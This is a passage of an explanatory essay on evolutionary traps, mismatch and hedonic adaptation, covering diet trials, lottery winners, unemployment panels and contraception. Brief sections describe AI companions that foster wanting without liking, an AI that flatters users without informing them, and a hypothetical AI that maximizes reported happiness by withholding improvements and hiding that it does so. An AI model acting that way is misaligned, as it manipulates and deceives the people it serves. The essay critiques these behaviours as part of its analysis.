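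In 1983 Gwynne and Rentz described male giant jewel beetles, an Australian species, trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Robertson and Blumstein, in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (2019), explain that the males judge a mate by size, red-brown colour and bumpy texture. Short brown beer bottles with small bumps around the base had all three. Males mobbed the bottles and ignored fertile females nearby. The manufacturer later removed the bumps, and the males went back to the females.

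Biologists call this an *evolutionary trap*. To demonstrate one, they must show that animals prefer an option, or at least fail to avoid it, and that those that choose it survive or reproduce less well than those that choose something else. A trap is severe if animals prefer the worse option, and an equal-preference trap if they like both options equally. Robertson and Blumstein searched 594 papers and found 43 that met this standard of evidence for species of known conservation status. Those papers covered 100 species, of which 53% were threatened, compared with 12% of birds and 20% of mammals generally. Traps may be causing some of these species' declines, but biologists may also find more traps in rare species because they study them more closely.

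Intelligence doesn't reliably predict which animals escape evolutionary traps. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* cites humans, who learn better than any other species and still overeat sugar and fat. Some animals escape without learning anything, because their existing responses happen to suit the new situation. Prey tend to flee an unfamiliar predator if it resembles one they know, if their ancestors faced many kinds of predator, or if failing to flee used to be much more harmful than fleeing unnecessarily. Variety in training similarly helped the CoinRun agent, which needed only a few levels with the coin moved.

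Other animals have to learn, which requires surviving the mistake, perceiving its result and meeting the same choice again. Australian predators that eat toxic cane toads differ in whether they survive. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* (Greggor, Clayton and colleagues, 2014) reports that small marsupials called planigales often swallow too little poison to kill them, and they avoid toads afterwards. Northern quolls can learn too, but they hunt boldly, attack large toads and die at the first attempt. To let quolls learn from a mistake they could survive, researchers fed them small dead toads coated with a drug that causes nausea. These quolls avoided live toads after their release.

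A frog that lays its eggs in a pond and leaves will never find out that the pond dried up. Gannets that follow fishing boats get an easy meal every time, but the discarded fish is poor food for their chicks. To stop following the boats, they would have to learn to avoid something that keeps rewarding them.

A person with a sweet tooth is in much the same position as the gannets. The person has thousands of chances to learn, but the pleasure comes at once and diabetes may take decades to develop. Unlike a gannet, though, a person can learn from experiments on other people.

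### What the food trials found

Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made mostly from cheap refined ingredients and additives, with little whole food. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of these foods on 20 adults who lived in a research hospital for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The meals offered on the two diets had closely matched amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. Staff served about twice as much food as people needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked.

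People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while on the unprocessed diet they lost 0.9 kg. They rated the two diets about equally pleasant, and their reports of hunger and fullness didn't differ significantly.

It would be easy to take this as proof of the sweet-tooth story, but people ate almost the same amount of sugar on both diets, 93 grams a day on the ultra-processed one and 97 on the other. Nor did they enjoy the ultra-processed food noticeably more. What changed may have been whatever brings a meal to an end, and there are several candidates for that:

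- **Speed.** People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because softer food needs less chewing, so they may have taken in more before they felt full.
- **Energy density.** Leaving out drinks, the ultra-processed meals packed about 85% more calories into each gram.
- **Protein.** People ate nearly the same amount of protein on both diets. If appetite aims at a fixed amount of protein, then food with proportionally less of it will lead people to eat more. Hall and colleagues calculated that this could explain at most half of the difference.

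These mechanisms have different inputs, so each suggests a different remedy. This is why Li and colleagues' procedure begins by naming the mechanism. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) isolated one of them in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*. They gave 41 adults two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one with textures that people eat quickly and one with textures that slow them down. The difference in speed affected how much people ate throughout the two weeks, and processing as such couldn't account for this because both diets were ultra-processed.

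Later comparisons of ultra-processed and minimally processed food had less dramatic results when the diets were healthier. The UPDATE trial, published in 2025, gave 55 overweight adults in England two eight-week diets that both followed official British dietary advice. They lost 2.06% of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food, or about 1.9 kg and 0.9 kg for someone weighing 90 kg.

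Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, argues that commentators have read too much into trials of ultra-processed food. In a Japanese trial, nine men ate 813 more calories a day on ultra-processed food, but they also got about 15 grams less fibre. In a Danish trial, men gained weight on an ultra-processed diet even when calories were held constant, but that diet had about a quarter of the fibre and twenty times the added sugar. Louie also points out that in the UPDATE trial, where both diets were free and delivered to the door, 18% dropped out while eating the minimally processed meals and nobody dropped out while eating the ultra-processed ones.

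Louie uses the dropout figures to defend ultra-processed food, since a diet that people abandon can't do them much good. The figures also fit a trap, in which people stick with the option that does less for them. But the difference in weight loss was small, and convenience or familiarity could explain why people stayed on the ultra-processed diet.

Louie asks, among other things, for trials that match the nutrients more closely. Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge*, reports on a trial that matched two meals on a dozen nutritional measures. The ultra-processed meal still caused a larger rise in insulin, and the metabolic differences were correlated with people's brain responses to pictures of food. This is some evidence that processing itself has an effect, though a rise in insulin after one meal doesn't show that people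 will overeat for months.

People also seem to correct for some of the problem. In Hall's trial, intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day, although in the second week people still ate 459 more calories a day than on the unprocessed diet. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* examined the meals from that trial and found that people are sensitive to calories in energy-rich meals, contrary to the idea that they eat them without noticing. Another reanalysis, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, attributes part of the difference between the diets to "human nutritional intelligence" about unprocessed food. If that is right, the old mechanism still works when it gets the inputs it evolved for, as a mismatch explanation would predict.

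### Wanting and liking an AI companion

The food trials didn't measure wanting separately from liking. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues measured the two separately for the desire for company. Warmth, shared confidences and interest in one's life have usually come from people who might also help in a crisis. An AI system can supply the warmth but can't do most of what a friend does.

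The researchers made five versions of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. Replies from the warmer, "relationship-seeking" versions included jokes, claims of feelings and experiences, and gradually more self-disclosure. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

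At first, people found the warm, relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points, because people had tired somewhat of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. Their desire for the warm versions didn't fade along with their liking. People who used the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points, and this gap widened over the month. They were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, even though their sense that the AI understood them declined.

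After four weeks, the warm versions had made no measurable difference to people's emotional health, loneliness or social connectedness. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, but this benefit shrank over the month.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of individual participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This figure means little by itself, because wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would have shown both if the two had been unrelated. The randomized comparison is better evidence. About one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. This rose to about one in every 11 if they also talked about emotional topics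 instead of politics. The first effect is modest, and its statistical support isn't strong (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test).

There are other reasons for caution. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the AI, and they may have been sad to lose it without craving it. A few minutes of use a day for a month may be too little to help or harm anyone's social life. The model was also much less capable than the best current ones, and a better companion might give more real help or be harder to give up.

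The trial does show how a product can come to exploit the desire for company without anyone intending it. Developers usually train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. The most engaging version in the trial was moderately warm, at 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.3. Very warm versions put people off, so in this case people's response to warmth does have an upper limit.

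### Doubts about mismatch explanations

It is easy to invent a story that blames some modern misery on a mind built for the savannah. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* observes that scientists have mostly worked without a clear definition of mismatch. Even with a definition, the story needs a reference environment, and there was never just one. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (Longman and Shaw, 2025) describes early members of our species living in deserts, rainforests, high mountains and the Arctic. Older ancestors lived in woodland and grassland.

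Griffiths and Bourrat answer that the reference environment is a weighted summary of the conditions a population lived in, not a particular place or time. This makes the concept defensible but limits its use. A mismatch claim is safest when something stayed roughly constant throughout human evolution and then changed in a documented way, as when intestinal worms nearly disappeared from rich countries. Wild foods were probably never as sweet as soda in any habitat, so the sweet tooth is also a fairly safe case. Claims about the size of ancestral groups, or about how parents shared childcare, depend much more on which ancestors one has in mind.

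A bad result is also weak evidence that the environment is new. Some water fleas grow armour when they detect chemical traces of predators. A flea that then ends up in a pool without predators has wasted the effort, but its rule may still be the best available, since any animal acting on imperfect information will sometimes guess wrong. Anxiety can likewise come from a mechanism that is working properly.

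The same facts sometimes fit opposite explanations. Li and colleagues report that the correlational evidence supports two hypotheses about depression after childbirth. One is that it is a mismatch, brought on partly by the lack of family support and exercise in modern life. The other is that it is an adaptation that leads mothers to invest less in a baby when conditions are poor.

Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, propose three tests for whether a disease results from evolutionary mismatch. The disease should be more common or severe in the new environment than in the old one, researchers should be able to trace it to a specific difference between the two, and they should find the biological mechanism that links that difference to the disease. Heart disease does well on the first two. It is rare among people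 who live by hunting, herding or small-scale farming, who also get five to ten times as much daily physical activity as adults in industrial societies. These groups are an imperfect stand-in for ancestral populations, since their ways of life have changed too. The third test is much harder to meet, and at the genetic level Lea and colleagues found only a handful of clear cases. In one, gene variants that protect against a parasite common in Africa also raise the risk of kidney disease among African Americans.

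Few proposed mismatches in human desires have undergone comparable checks. For the sweet tooth, there is a plausible mechanism and good documentation that the foods it responds to have changed, but the best-known trial of modern food points to other mechanisms. For AI companions, a randomized trial has tested the effects, but the account of what the desire for company evolved to do is still an assumption.

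Longman and Shaw are testing a much broader claim, the Environmental Mismatch Hypothesis. It holds that industrial surroundings as a whole, with their noise, pollution and lack of nature, have changed faster than people can adapt and are impairing basic biological functions. University of Zurich's *Humans Are Evolved for Nature, Not Cities* (2025) describes their view that traffic and work set off the same stress response as our ancestors' occasional encounters with lions, but leave no time to recover. They also cite falling fertility rates as a sign of biological harm, although contraception and later marriage could lower birth rates among healthy people.

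To test the hypothesis, Longman, Todorova and colleagues (2026), in *Outpaced by industry*, had 25 healthy adults spend 90 minutes in an industrial area and, on a separate occasion, 90 minutes in a forest, in a balanced random order. After each visit they cycled to exhaustion in a laboratory. They lasted 13.5 minutes after the industrial visit and 14.6 after the forest (p = 0.007). Measures of heart and lung function were similar, but after the industrial visit people were in a worse mood and gave up at a lower level of perceived effort. That suggests the surroundings affected their willingness to continue more than their physical capacity. But the participants knew where they had been, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

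In a follow-up study, *Running wild*, the same group (Putland, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) asked 47 young adults to run for half an hour at a fixed level of effort, once in ancient woodland and once on an industrial estate. The runners covered slightly more ground in the woodland, although it was hillier and often muddy. They also enjoyed the woodland run far more and were much keener to repeat it.

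Both studies compare an attractive place with an ugly one, so they can't show whether people respond to nature or to pleasant surroundings in general. A handsome old street would have been a useful third condition. If the results hold up, they describe a forced mismatch in which the desire is sound. The runners ran farther in the woodland and also preferred it, so they still liked the place that was better for them. People who live in ugly, noisy districts often know they would rather live elsewhere but lack the money or opportunity to move, and correcting their desires wouldn't change that.

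### Signs that a desire has lost its object

A desire still tracks what it used to track if satisfying it more fully brings more of that thing, and not just more of the cues that used to accompany it. Suppose someone talks to a warm AI companion every evening, looks forward to it, and after a year still has nobody who would drive them to hospital. If allies were part of what the desire for company used to bring, this person's desire is no longer bringing them.

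Another sign is that the most tempting option provides the least. Ranking the options twice, once by how strongly they attract people and once by what they provide, can reveal this. The two rankings would be broadly similar for wild foods, but in a supermarket, soda is near the top of the first and the bottom of the second. It also helps to ask who put the soda there. Like the cuckoo, a company that earns more when people want its product more has an incentive to make it tempting, whatever happens to them afterwards.

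It is also a warning sign when people want something more but don't enjoy it or benefit from it more. Fading enjoyment alone isn't enough to show a problem, because people tire of good books and good jobs too. Feeling fine doesn't show that a desire still tracks what it used to, since Hall's participants felt no hungrier or fuller on the diet that led them to eat 500 extra calories a day.

A person can test for effects that appear within weeks by copying the design of Hall's trial. They decide what to record, such as sleep, weight or the number of friends they see, then spend two weeks with the thing they desire and two without it. Detecting harm that takes twenty years to appear requires evidence from people who started earlier, which may not exist for a new technology.

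In that case, people can still work through the procedure in advance by listing what a desire currently brings them and asking which of those things a new product could supply separately. For example, praise from a colleague feels good and usually means that the work impressed someone who could have said otherwise. An AI system that flatters all its users can supply the good feeling without any information about the quality of the work. A writer who relied on it could feel encouraged for years without improving.

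## Checking whether satisfaction will last

Fulfilling a desire may bring people everything it used to and still make them less happy than they hoped. Someone who moves to a larger flat may be delighted for a month and then stop noticing the extra room. Psychologists call this *hedonic adaptation*, the return of happiness toward its earlier level after circumstances change. Adaptation makes it hard to judge a new environment by how happy people are in it, because people who feel much as they did before may have gained nothing, or may have gained a great deal and got used to it.

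### Why happiness would adapt

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005; final version 2007), the economists Rayo and Becker treat happiness as a measuring instrument. Their example is a forager looking for fruit. Natural selection couldn't build in knowledge of the best route on a given day, but it could favour foragers who felt better when they came home with more fruit. The forager then chooses a route by comparing how happy each is likely to make her.

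Two limits make this difficult. Happiness has a floor and a ceiling, which Rayo and Becker set at 0 and 1, and the forager can't distinguish two routes if their expected happiness is too similar. So selection favours whatever form of happiness makes the best route feel most different from a slightly worse one. If y is the amount of fruit, V(y) is the happiness it produces, and f_best and f_worse are the probability distributions of fruit on the two routes, the difference she can feel is

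∫ V(y) [f_best(y) − f_worse(y)] dy.

This is largest when V is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. When luck spreads the harvests in the same bell-shaped curve around each route's average, the two curves cross once, halfway between the averages. Harvests above the crossing are more likely on the best route, so the most useful happiness function jumps from 0 to 1 there. As the forager's perception gets finer, she confuses the best route only with routes closer and closer to it, so in the limit the jump is at the best route's average harvest. This is her *reference point*, the level of fortune against which she feels better or worse off.

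The reference point has to move because a fixed one can hide the difference between two good options. Suppose that in a lean season the best route yields 80 pieces of fruit on average and another yields 76, each with a standard deviation of 10. With a reference point of 78, the forager will be happy 58% of the time on the best route and 42% on the other, a difference she can easily feel. In a good season both routes yield 20 more. If her reference point stays at 78, she will be happy 98.6% of the time on one route and 96.4% on the other, and she may not notice the difference. Raising it to 98 restores the original gap. A fixed scale that rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 100 for 200 pieces would work in every season, but the better route would never feel more than 2 points better. Rayo and Becker compare adaptation to the pupil of an eye, which widens in the dark so that small differences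 in brightness remain visible.

An earlier draft, Rayo and Becker's *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness* (2004), explains the same result in terms of incentives. Because happiness has a maximum, it is a scarce reward, and giving it for a harvest the forager would have brought home anyway achieves little.

The best reference point is thus the best available prediction of how well she can do. That prediction is her last harvest if conditions carry over completely from one season to the next, and a weighted average of past harvests if they carry over in a more complicated way. Her neighbours' harvests also help predict hers, because they show whether the season is good for everyone, and Rayo and Becker derive envy from this. They also derive the less familiar result that people should get used to their neighbours' success, so a neighbour who has always been richer should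 bother them less than one who overtook them last year.

### How a windfall fades

Suppose a person's fortune has been 100 for a long time and then jumps permanently to 200. Each period, the reference point r closes half the gap between itself and the current fortune y:

r(next) = r + ½(y − r).

This is Rayo and Becker's weighted average with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Period | Fortune | Reference point | Felt gain |
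|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 175 | 25 |
| 3 | 200 | 187.5 | 12.5 |

Over ten periods the felt gains add up to about 200. Someone who expected to keep feeling the first period's gain would have predicted 1,000. To feel 100 better off in every period, the person would need their fortune to rise by another 50 each time.

If the fortune drops back to 100 in period 3, the person feels 87.5 worse off, even though they have what they started with. The felt loss then halves each period, and the losses eventually total 175, the same as the three earlier gains. The windfall therefore adds nothing to the person's happiness overall, although they had twice as much to spend for three periods.

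The example assumes that feelings are proportional to the gap, which is true in only one version of the model, where the energy the body spends on a feeling rises with the square of the feeling's strength. If energy use rises more steeply, large gaps feel only somewhat stronger than small ones, and satisfaction lasts longer. If it rises with the fourth power, for instance, the felt gain falls by about a fifth each period instead of by half.

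Adaptation may also be incomplete. If good and bad fortune usually passed quickly in the environment that formed the mechanism, the best prediction would always fall between current conditions and the long-run average. After the jump to 200, the reference point might then settle at 150, leaving a permanent felt gain of 50. Adaptation itself would then go wrong out of distribution, because a mechanism suited to passing changes would never fully adjust to a lasting one. Allowing for partial adaptation also makes the model harder to test, since with suitable weights it can fit fast, slow or partial adaptation.

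### Why people would not see it coming

In *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2010) argue that selection would have favoured people who don't foresee their own adaptation. A forager who knew that a big harvest today would make her harder to please tomorrow might hold back. They distinguish *decision utility*, the anticipated satisfaction that guides a choice, from *experienced utility*, the satisfaction that follows. The two correspond roughly to wanting and liking.

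Their model has two periods, with a choice in each. For example, a forager first chooses a valley to live in and then how to forage there. With good foraging, one valley yields 200 pieces of fruit a season on average and the other 100, give or take 10. To choose well, she must feel a strong pull toward the better valley. A reference point of 200 creates that pull, because she expects to exceed it, and so be happy, in about half of all seasons in the better valley and almost never in the poorer one.

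Once she has settled in the poorer valley, every way of foraging there falls far short of that reference point of 200, so all of them feel equally hopeless. The reference point has to drop to 100 to help her choose among them. She will then be happy in about half of all seasons, just as she would have been in the better valley. But if she had known this beforehand, the better valley would not have attracted her. Selection therefore favours foragers who expect the choice of valley to matter more to their happiness than it will.

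We should expect people to overestimate both how much good outcomes will please them and how much bad ones will hurt. Robson and Samuelson begin with David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people expect they would be happier living in California, although Californians are no happier than other Americans. Schkade and Kahneman concluded that "Nothing ... will make as much difference as you think."

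Robson and Samuelson reject the advice that people should correct their wants by forecasting their feelings more accurately. In their model, the better valley does yield more food, so a forager who goes there because she overestimates how satisfied she will be still makes the right choice. A person who perfectly foresees their own adaptation can choose very badly. In one example, they invest as much as possible for the future and ignore the cost because they know they will get used to it. These choices are bad by the standard of evolutionary fitness, but even someone who doesn't care about fitness may prefer the valley where their children get enough to eat, whether or not they would feel happier there.

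One simpler explanation for the California result is that people asked about California think of sunshine, while people who live there think mostly about work and traffic. Both models show what selection would favour if feelings were limited in certain ways, but whether people adapt, and to what, is a separate question that needs evidence.

### Lottery winners

The most famous evidence comes from *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 people from the same parts of Illinois and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than their neighbours and took less pleasure in everyday events. Many psychologists saw this as evidence for a *hedonic treadmill*, in which people keep pursuing happiness but always return to the level they started at.

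The study is too small to support that conclusion. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, expressed its result as an estimated gain of 0.014 standard deviations of happiness per $100,000, with a standard error of 0.025. For the average prize, about $1.2 million in 2011 dollars, the result is compatible with effects ranging from a loss of 0.4 standard deviations to a gain of 0.7. The accident victims were also less happy than the popular version of the story suggests. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, recalculated their happiness as about 0.75 standard deviations below the comparison group's, which most psychologists would call a large gap.

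Lindqvist and colleagues then ran a far better test, surveying 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared players only within groups where chance alone had decided who won how much, and they published their analysis plan before seeing the answers. The survey invitation didn't mention lotteries, so that players wouldn't answer as they thought a lottery winner should.

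Each $100,000 won raised satisfaction with life as a whole by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If the effect grew in proportion, a million dollars would add only about 0.7 points. The effect showed no sign of fading with time since the win. The gain in self-rated happiness was smaller, at 0.016 standard deviations, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect on mental health was similarly small. Although people who report high life satisfaction nearly always report high happiness too, the difference between the effects on the two measures was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

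If the reference point closed half the gap every year, only 3% of the initial felt gain would be left after five years. The happiness ratings are compatible with this, but the life satisfaction ratings are not. Winners may have been much happier at first, but the survey would have missed this because it included nobody in the first five years after a win. The year someone won was also not random, so early and late winners may have differed in other ways.

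Money may have affected the two ratings differently because people consider different things when they answer. Someone rating their life as a whole is likely to think about their finances, and the winners' finances were better. They had mostly spent their prizes slowly and cut back only modestly on work. Their satisfaction with their finances rose by 0.067 standard deviations per $100,000 and accounted statistically for about three-quarters of the effect on life satisfaction. Unlike life satisfaction, financial satisfaction declined over the years.

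### Unemployment, disability and marriage

Lotteries test only one kind of change. To study other kinds, researchers use panels, in which the same people answer the same questions year after year. This avoids a weakness of the 1978 study, which couldn't show how happy anyone had been before the accident or the win.

*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) analysed 20 annual rounds of a German panel survey, with over 130,000 ratings of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. Satisfaction peaked around the time of a wedding, and after some years marriage had no detectable effect. Losing a spouse caused the largest immediate drop of any event examined, but most of it was gone after two years. The drop from unemployment lasted longer. Men were 0.76 points less satisfied in their first year of unemployment than when they were neither working nor looking for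 work, and still 0.52 points less satisfied after five years or more, although the second figure is uncertain because few men in the sample were unemployed that long.

Being laid off, as distinct from being out of work, had no lasting effect. A layoff is a single event, but unemployment keeps producing new ones, such as rejected applications and bills people can't pay. That may be why people don't get used to it. Severe disability may be similar, since it can bring new pain and new obstacles every day. Diener and colleagues describe two national panels that followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Those with a certified disability of 100% ended up 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied than before and recovered very little.

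These panels don't settle how completely people adapt. Clark and colleagues couldn't rule out full recovery from widowhood, divorce or layoffs, but their sample included only 123 widowers. Earlier analyses of the same German panel, which Diener and colleagues summarize, found that widows had nearly but not fully recovered after about eight years, and that divorce and layoffs had lasting effects. Two of the researchers worked on both papers, so the disagreement probably comes more from statistical methods than from anyone's prior view of the treadmill.

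More recent work also finds that recovery depends on the event. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* (2020) followed 355 East Germans who were 23 in 1996. In all 16 surveys up to 2016, those who had never been unemployed were the most satisfied and those who had been unemployed repeatedly were the least satisfied, although by the end only 2% were out of work. But unhappy people are also more likely to lose their jobs, so unemployment may not explain the whole gap. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* (2018) used Americans' reports of how they felt during daily activities. Women who had lost a job reported more sadness, stress and pain than other women for the first two years, and the differences then shrank. Men's ratings of their lives also seemed to recover, but this pattern disappeared once the researchers adjusted for marriage, employment and income,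 so the men may have recovered because their circumstances improved rather than because they got used to having lost a job.

Averages also hide large differences between people. Over 17 years of the German panel, 24% of respondents ended up significantly happier or less happy than when they began. A meta-analysis described in *Predicting wellbeing over one year* (2023) found that some people adapt to events such as having children or becoming unemployed while others don't. People therefore can't rely on an average to predict whether they will get used to a new way of life.

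### How well people forecast their feelings

People can make up for adaptation only if they expect it. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Stutzer and Odermatt, 2017) tests whether they do. It looks at people who had recently married, separated or divorced, lost a spouse, lost their job or become disabled, and compares how satisfied they expected to be in five years with how satisfied they actually were five years later.

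The forecasts were systematically wrong. After widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage, at least part of the error seems to have come from adaptation that people hadn't foreseen. This doesn't contradict the panel evidence that people recover poorly from disability and unemployment, because even a small recovery can be more than they expected.

The result fits Robson and Samuelson's prediction but doesn't test it directly. Their prediction is about what people expect before they choose, but these people made their forecasts after the event, and most of the events were not things anyone would choose. Still, people forecast wrongly even though they already knew what the first weeks or months of their new situation were like, and someone judging an environment they have never lived in has less to go on.

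Errors in predicting satisfaction do the most harm when people compare things they adapt to at different speeds. *Happiness research* (2019), from Odermatt and Stutzer's university, the University of Basel, reports that people adapt easily to material goods but less easily to social circumstances. Suppose someone takes a job with higher pay in a city where they know nobody. When they decide, the bigger salary and the loss of their friends may seem to matter about equally. Two years later they may be used to the salary and still be lonely. If they had overestimated both effects by the same proportion, they would still have compared them correctly.

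### What happiness, life satisfaction and choices can compare

To find out whether people are better off in a new environment than in the old one, researchers could ask them how happy they feel, ask how satisfied they are with their lives, or watch which environment they choose. Adaptation affects each of these measures differently.

Reported happiness is the hardest measure to compare across environments. In Rayo and Becker's model, average happiness returns to the same level in every environment, so equal readings from two environments can't show which is better. A difference that persists for years is more informative, because adaptation hasn't removed it. The lasting unhappiness of disabled people is good evidence that something is wrong. Lottery winners feel much like everyone else, but that doesn't show that their money is useless to them.

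Life satisfaction tracks lasting circumstances better. It stayed higher among the Swedish winners, and around the year 2000 it averaged 7.85 out of 10 in Canada and 4.65 in Russia, which would be surprising if people adapted completely to their country's conditions. But people's standards can change too. In a 1971 survey mentioned by Clark and colleagues, people who had earned more in the past wanted a larger income before they would call it "good". Life satisfaction scores are therefore most comparable when chance has divided people from the same society between two conditions, as the Swedish lotteries did. If a new environment also changes what people think a good life is, their scores may not be comparable with earlier ones.

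When one person chooses between two environments, they judge both against the same reference point, an advantage that neither rating has. Their ranking may be right even if they exaggerate how much happier the better option will make them. But a choice doesn't show how large the difference is, and someone who has never lived in one of the environments may be judging an imagined version of it. The most useful choices come from people who have lived in both long enough to get used to them.

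An AI system that maximized any one of these readings would exploit that reading's weaknesses. If the target were reported happiness, the system would manage people's reference points. In the version of the model where happiness depends only on whether fortune exceeds the reference point, and not by how much, large improvements are wasteful. Raising someone's fortune by 1 each period, as in the earlier example, would eventually keep it 2 above the reference point for as long as the rises continued, but a smaller gap would make the person just as happy. The system would do best by holding back most improvements and releasing them slowly. Rayo and Becker point out that such a schedule works only if the reference point follows past results automatically. If it follows what people believe they could have had, the system would have to keep them from finding out that improvements were being held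 back. It would also have little reason to restore a freedom whose loss people had got used to.

A system that maximized life satisfaction would give more weight to money, health and work, which is closer to what most people would ask for. It would hand out lottery prizes even if nobody felt happier. It could also raise satisfaction ratings by persuading people to expect less from life, which might be easier than curing their illnesses.

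If the system maximized the satisfaction of people's choices, it would give them whatever attracted them most when they chose. It would move people to California and sell them the larger flat. It would have no reason to warn them that they would soon stop noticing the extra room, and if they then wanted an even larger flat, it would treat that as another preference to satisfy. In the trial of AI companions, people kept wanting the warm versions even as they enjoyed them less, and this system would keep supplying them.

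It would be safer to check the readings against each other and against facts that don't depend on a reference point, such as hours of pain, nights of sleep, or whether someone has a friend who would take them to hospital. It matters little that people feel no happier than before if they chose an environment, are healthier there, and say years later that they would choose it again. But when people feel no happier and would leave if they could, adaptation does little to justify keeping them there.

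## Using past technologies to predict how values will change

People have taken their values into new environments many times, such as when farming, contraception and television spread. In some of these cases, economists and historians can trace moral opinion over decades or even centuries. Philosophers call it *technomoral change* when a technology changes moral beliefs or practices. Past cases can help predict how a new technology will affect a value, but only if researchers can distinguish a change in values from a change in behavior alone.

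### Separating values from circumstances

When air fares fall, someone may start visiting their parents every month instead of once a year because the visits cost less, not because they love their parents more. People with the same values may also behave differently because they have new options, or new beliefs about what an action will lead to.

Dutch family doctors went through a change of this kind when the contraceptive pill arrived in the early 1960s, as *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) explains. They had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives, which often failed, because they didn't want to add to the number of abortions. The pill was very reliable, so the same concern now gave them a reason to prescribe it.

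It can also be hard to tell what people originally valued. Sometimes most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it because each thinks the others accept it. Van de Poel gives the example of female genital cutting, which is more common than support for it in most of the countries UNICEF surveyed. If members of such a group discover that others also reject the norm, it may collapse quickly, and an outsider may wrongly conclude that their values suddenly changed. In the Netherlands, too, private opinion about sex had started to shift before the pill arrived, while the public norm was still strict.

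Ideally, a researcher would know what people did, what they gave up to do it, what they expected to result, and what they privately approved of. Few historical records include all of this. The best substitute is to compare people who grew up with different values but now live in the same circumstances, or people who had the same upbringing but now live in different circumstances.

### Contraception and premarital sex

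Between 1710 and 1750, 69% of criminal cases in New Haven, Connecticut, were for premarital sex. In 1900, only 6% of American women had had premarital sex by the age of 19, but the figure is now 75%. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) attributes the change to better contraception. It also shows that approval lagged behind practice. In 1968, about 40% of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, but only 15% of women held a permissive view of it. By 1983, the figures were 73% and 45%.

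To explain this, they built a mathematical model in which a young woman weighs the pleasure of sex against the risk of having a child outside marriage. A child would reduce her earnings, hurt her chances of a good marriage, and make her feel ashamed. Her parents decide how much effort to put into teaching her that shame. Because they care about her welfare, they have less reason to make the effort when an accidental pregnancy is less likely.

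The model's estimate of that risk starts from the annual failure rate of contraception, which was 72% in 1900, when many couples used none. If an unmarried teenager is sexually active for 13% of each year, her chance of getting through six years without a pregnancy is

(1 − 0.72 × 0.13)⁶ ≈ 0.55.

By 2002 the failure rate had fallen to 28%, which raises her chance to 0.80.

The model can also vary the contraception while leaving the parents' teaching as it was, or the reverse. The table gives the share of young women who have premarital sex in each case.

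| | Contraception of 1900 | Contraception of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents teach shame as in 1900 | 26% | 53% |
| Parents teach shame as in 2000 | 43% | 64% |

The total rise is 38 points. If contraception improves first, it adds 27 points and the change in teaching adds 11. If the teaching changes first, it adds 17 points and better contraception adds 21. The change in values therefore accounts for 29% to 45% of the rise, and better contraception accounts for the rest.

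These percentages are rough, since the model starts from 26% in 1900, when the true figure was 6%. They also depend on the assumption that parents teach shame to protect their daughters. Parents who thought premarital sex was a sin would have had reason to keep teaching it however reliable contraception became.

The pill made very little difference to American teenagers, few of whom used it, though it usually gets the credit or blame for this change. The rise in the share of teenagers using any contraception, from 40% to 80% over the century, mattered more, as did the growing reliability of each method. A forecaster in 1960 who considered only the pill's effects would have missed most of what was changing.

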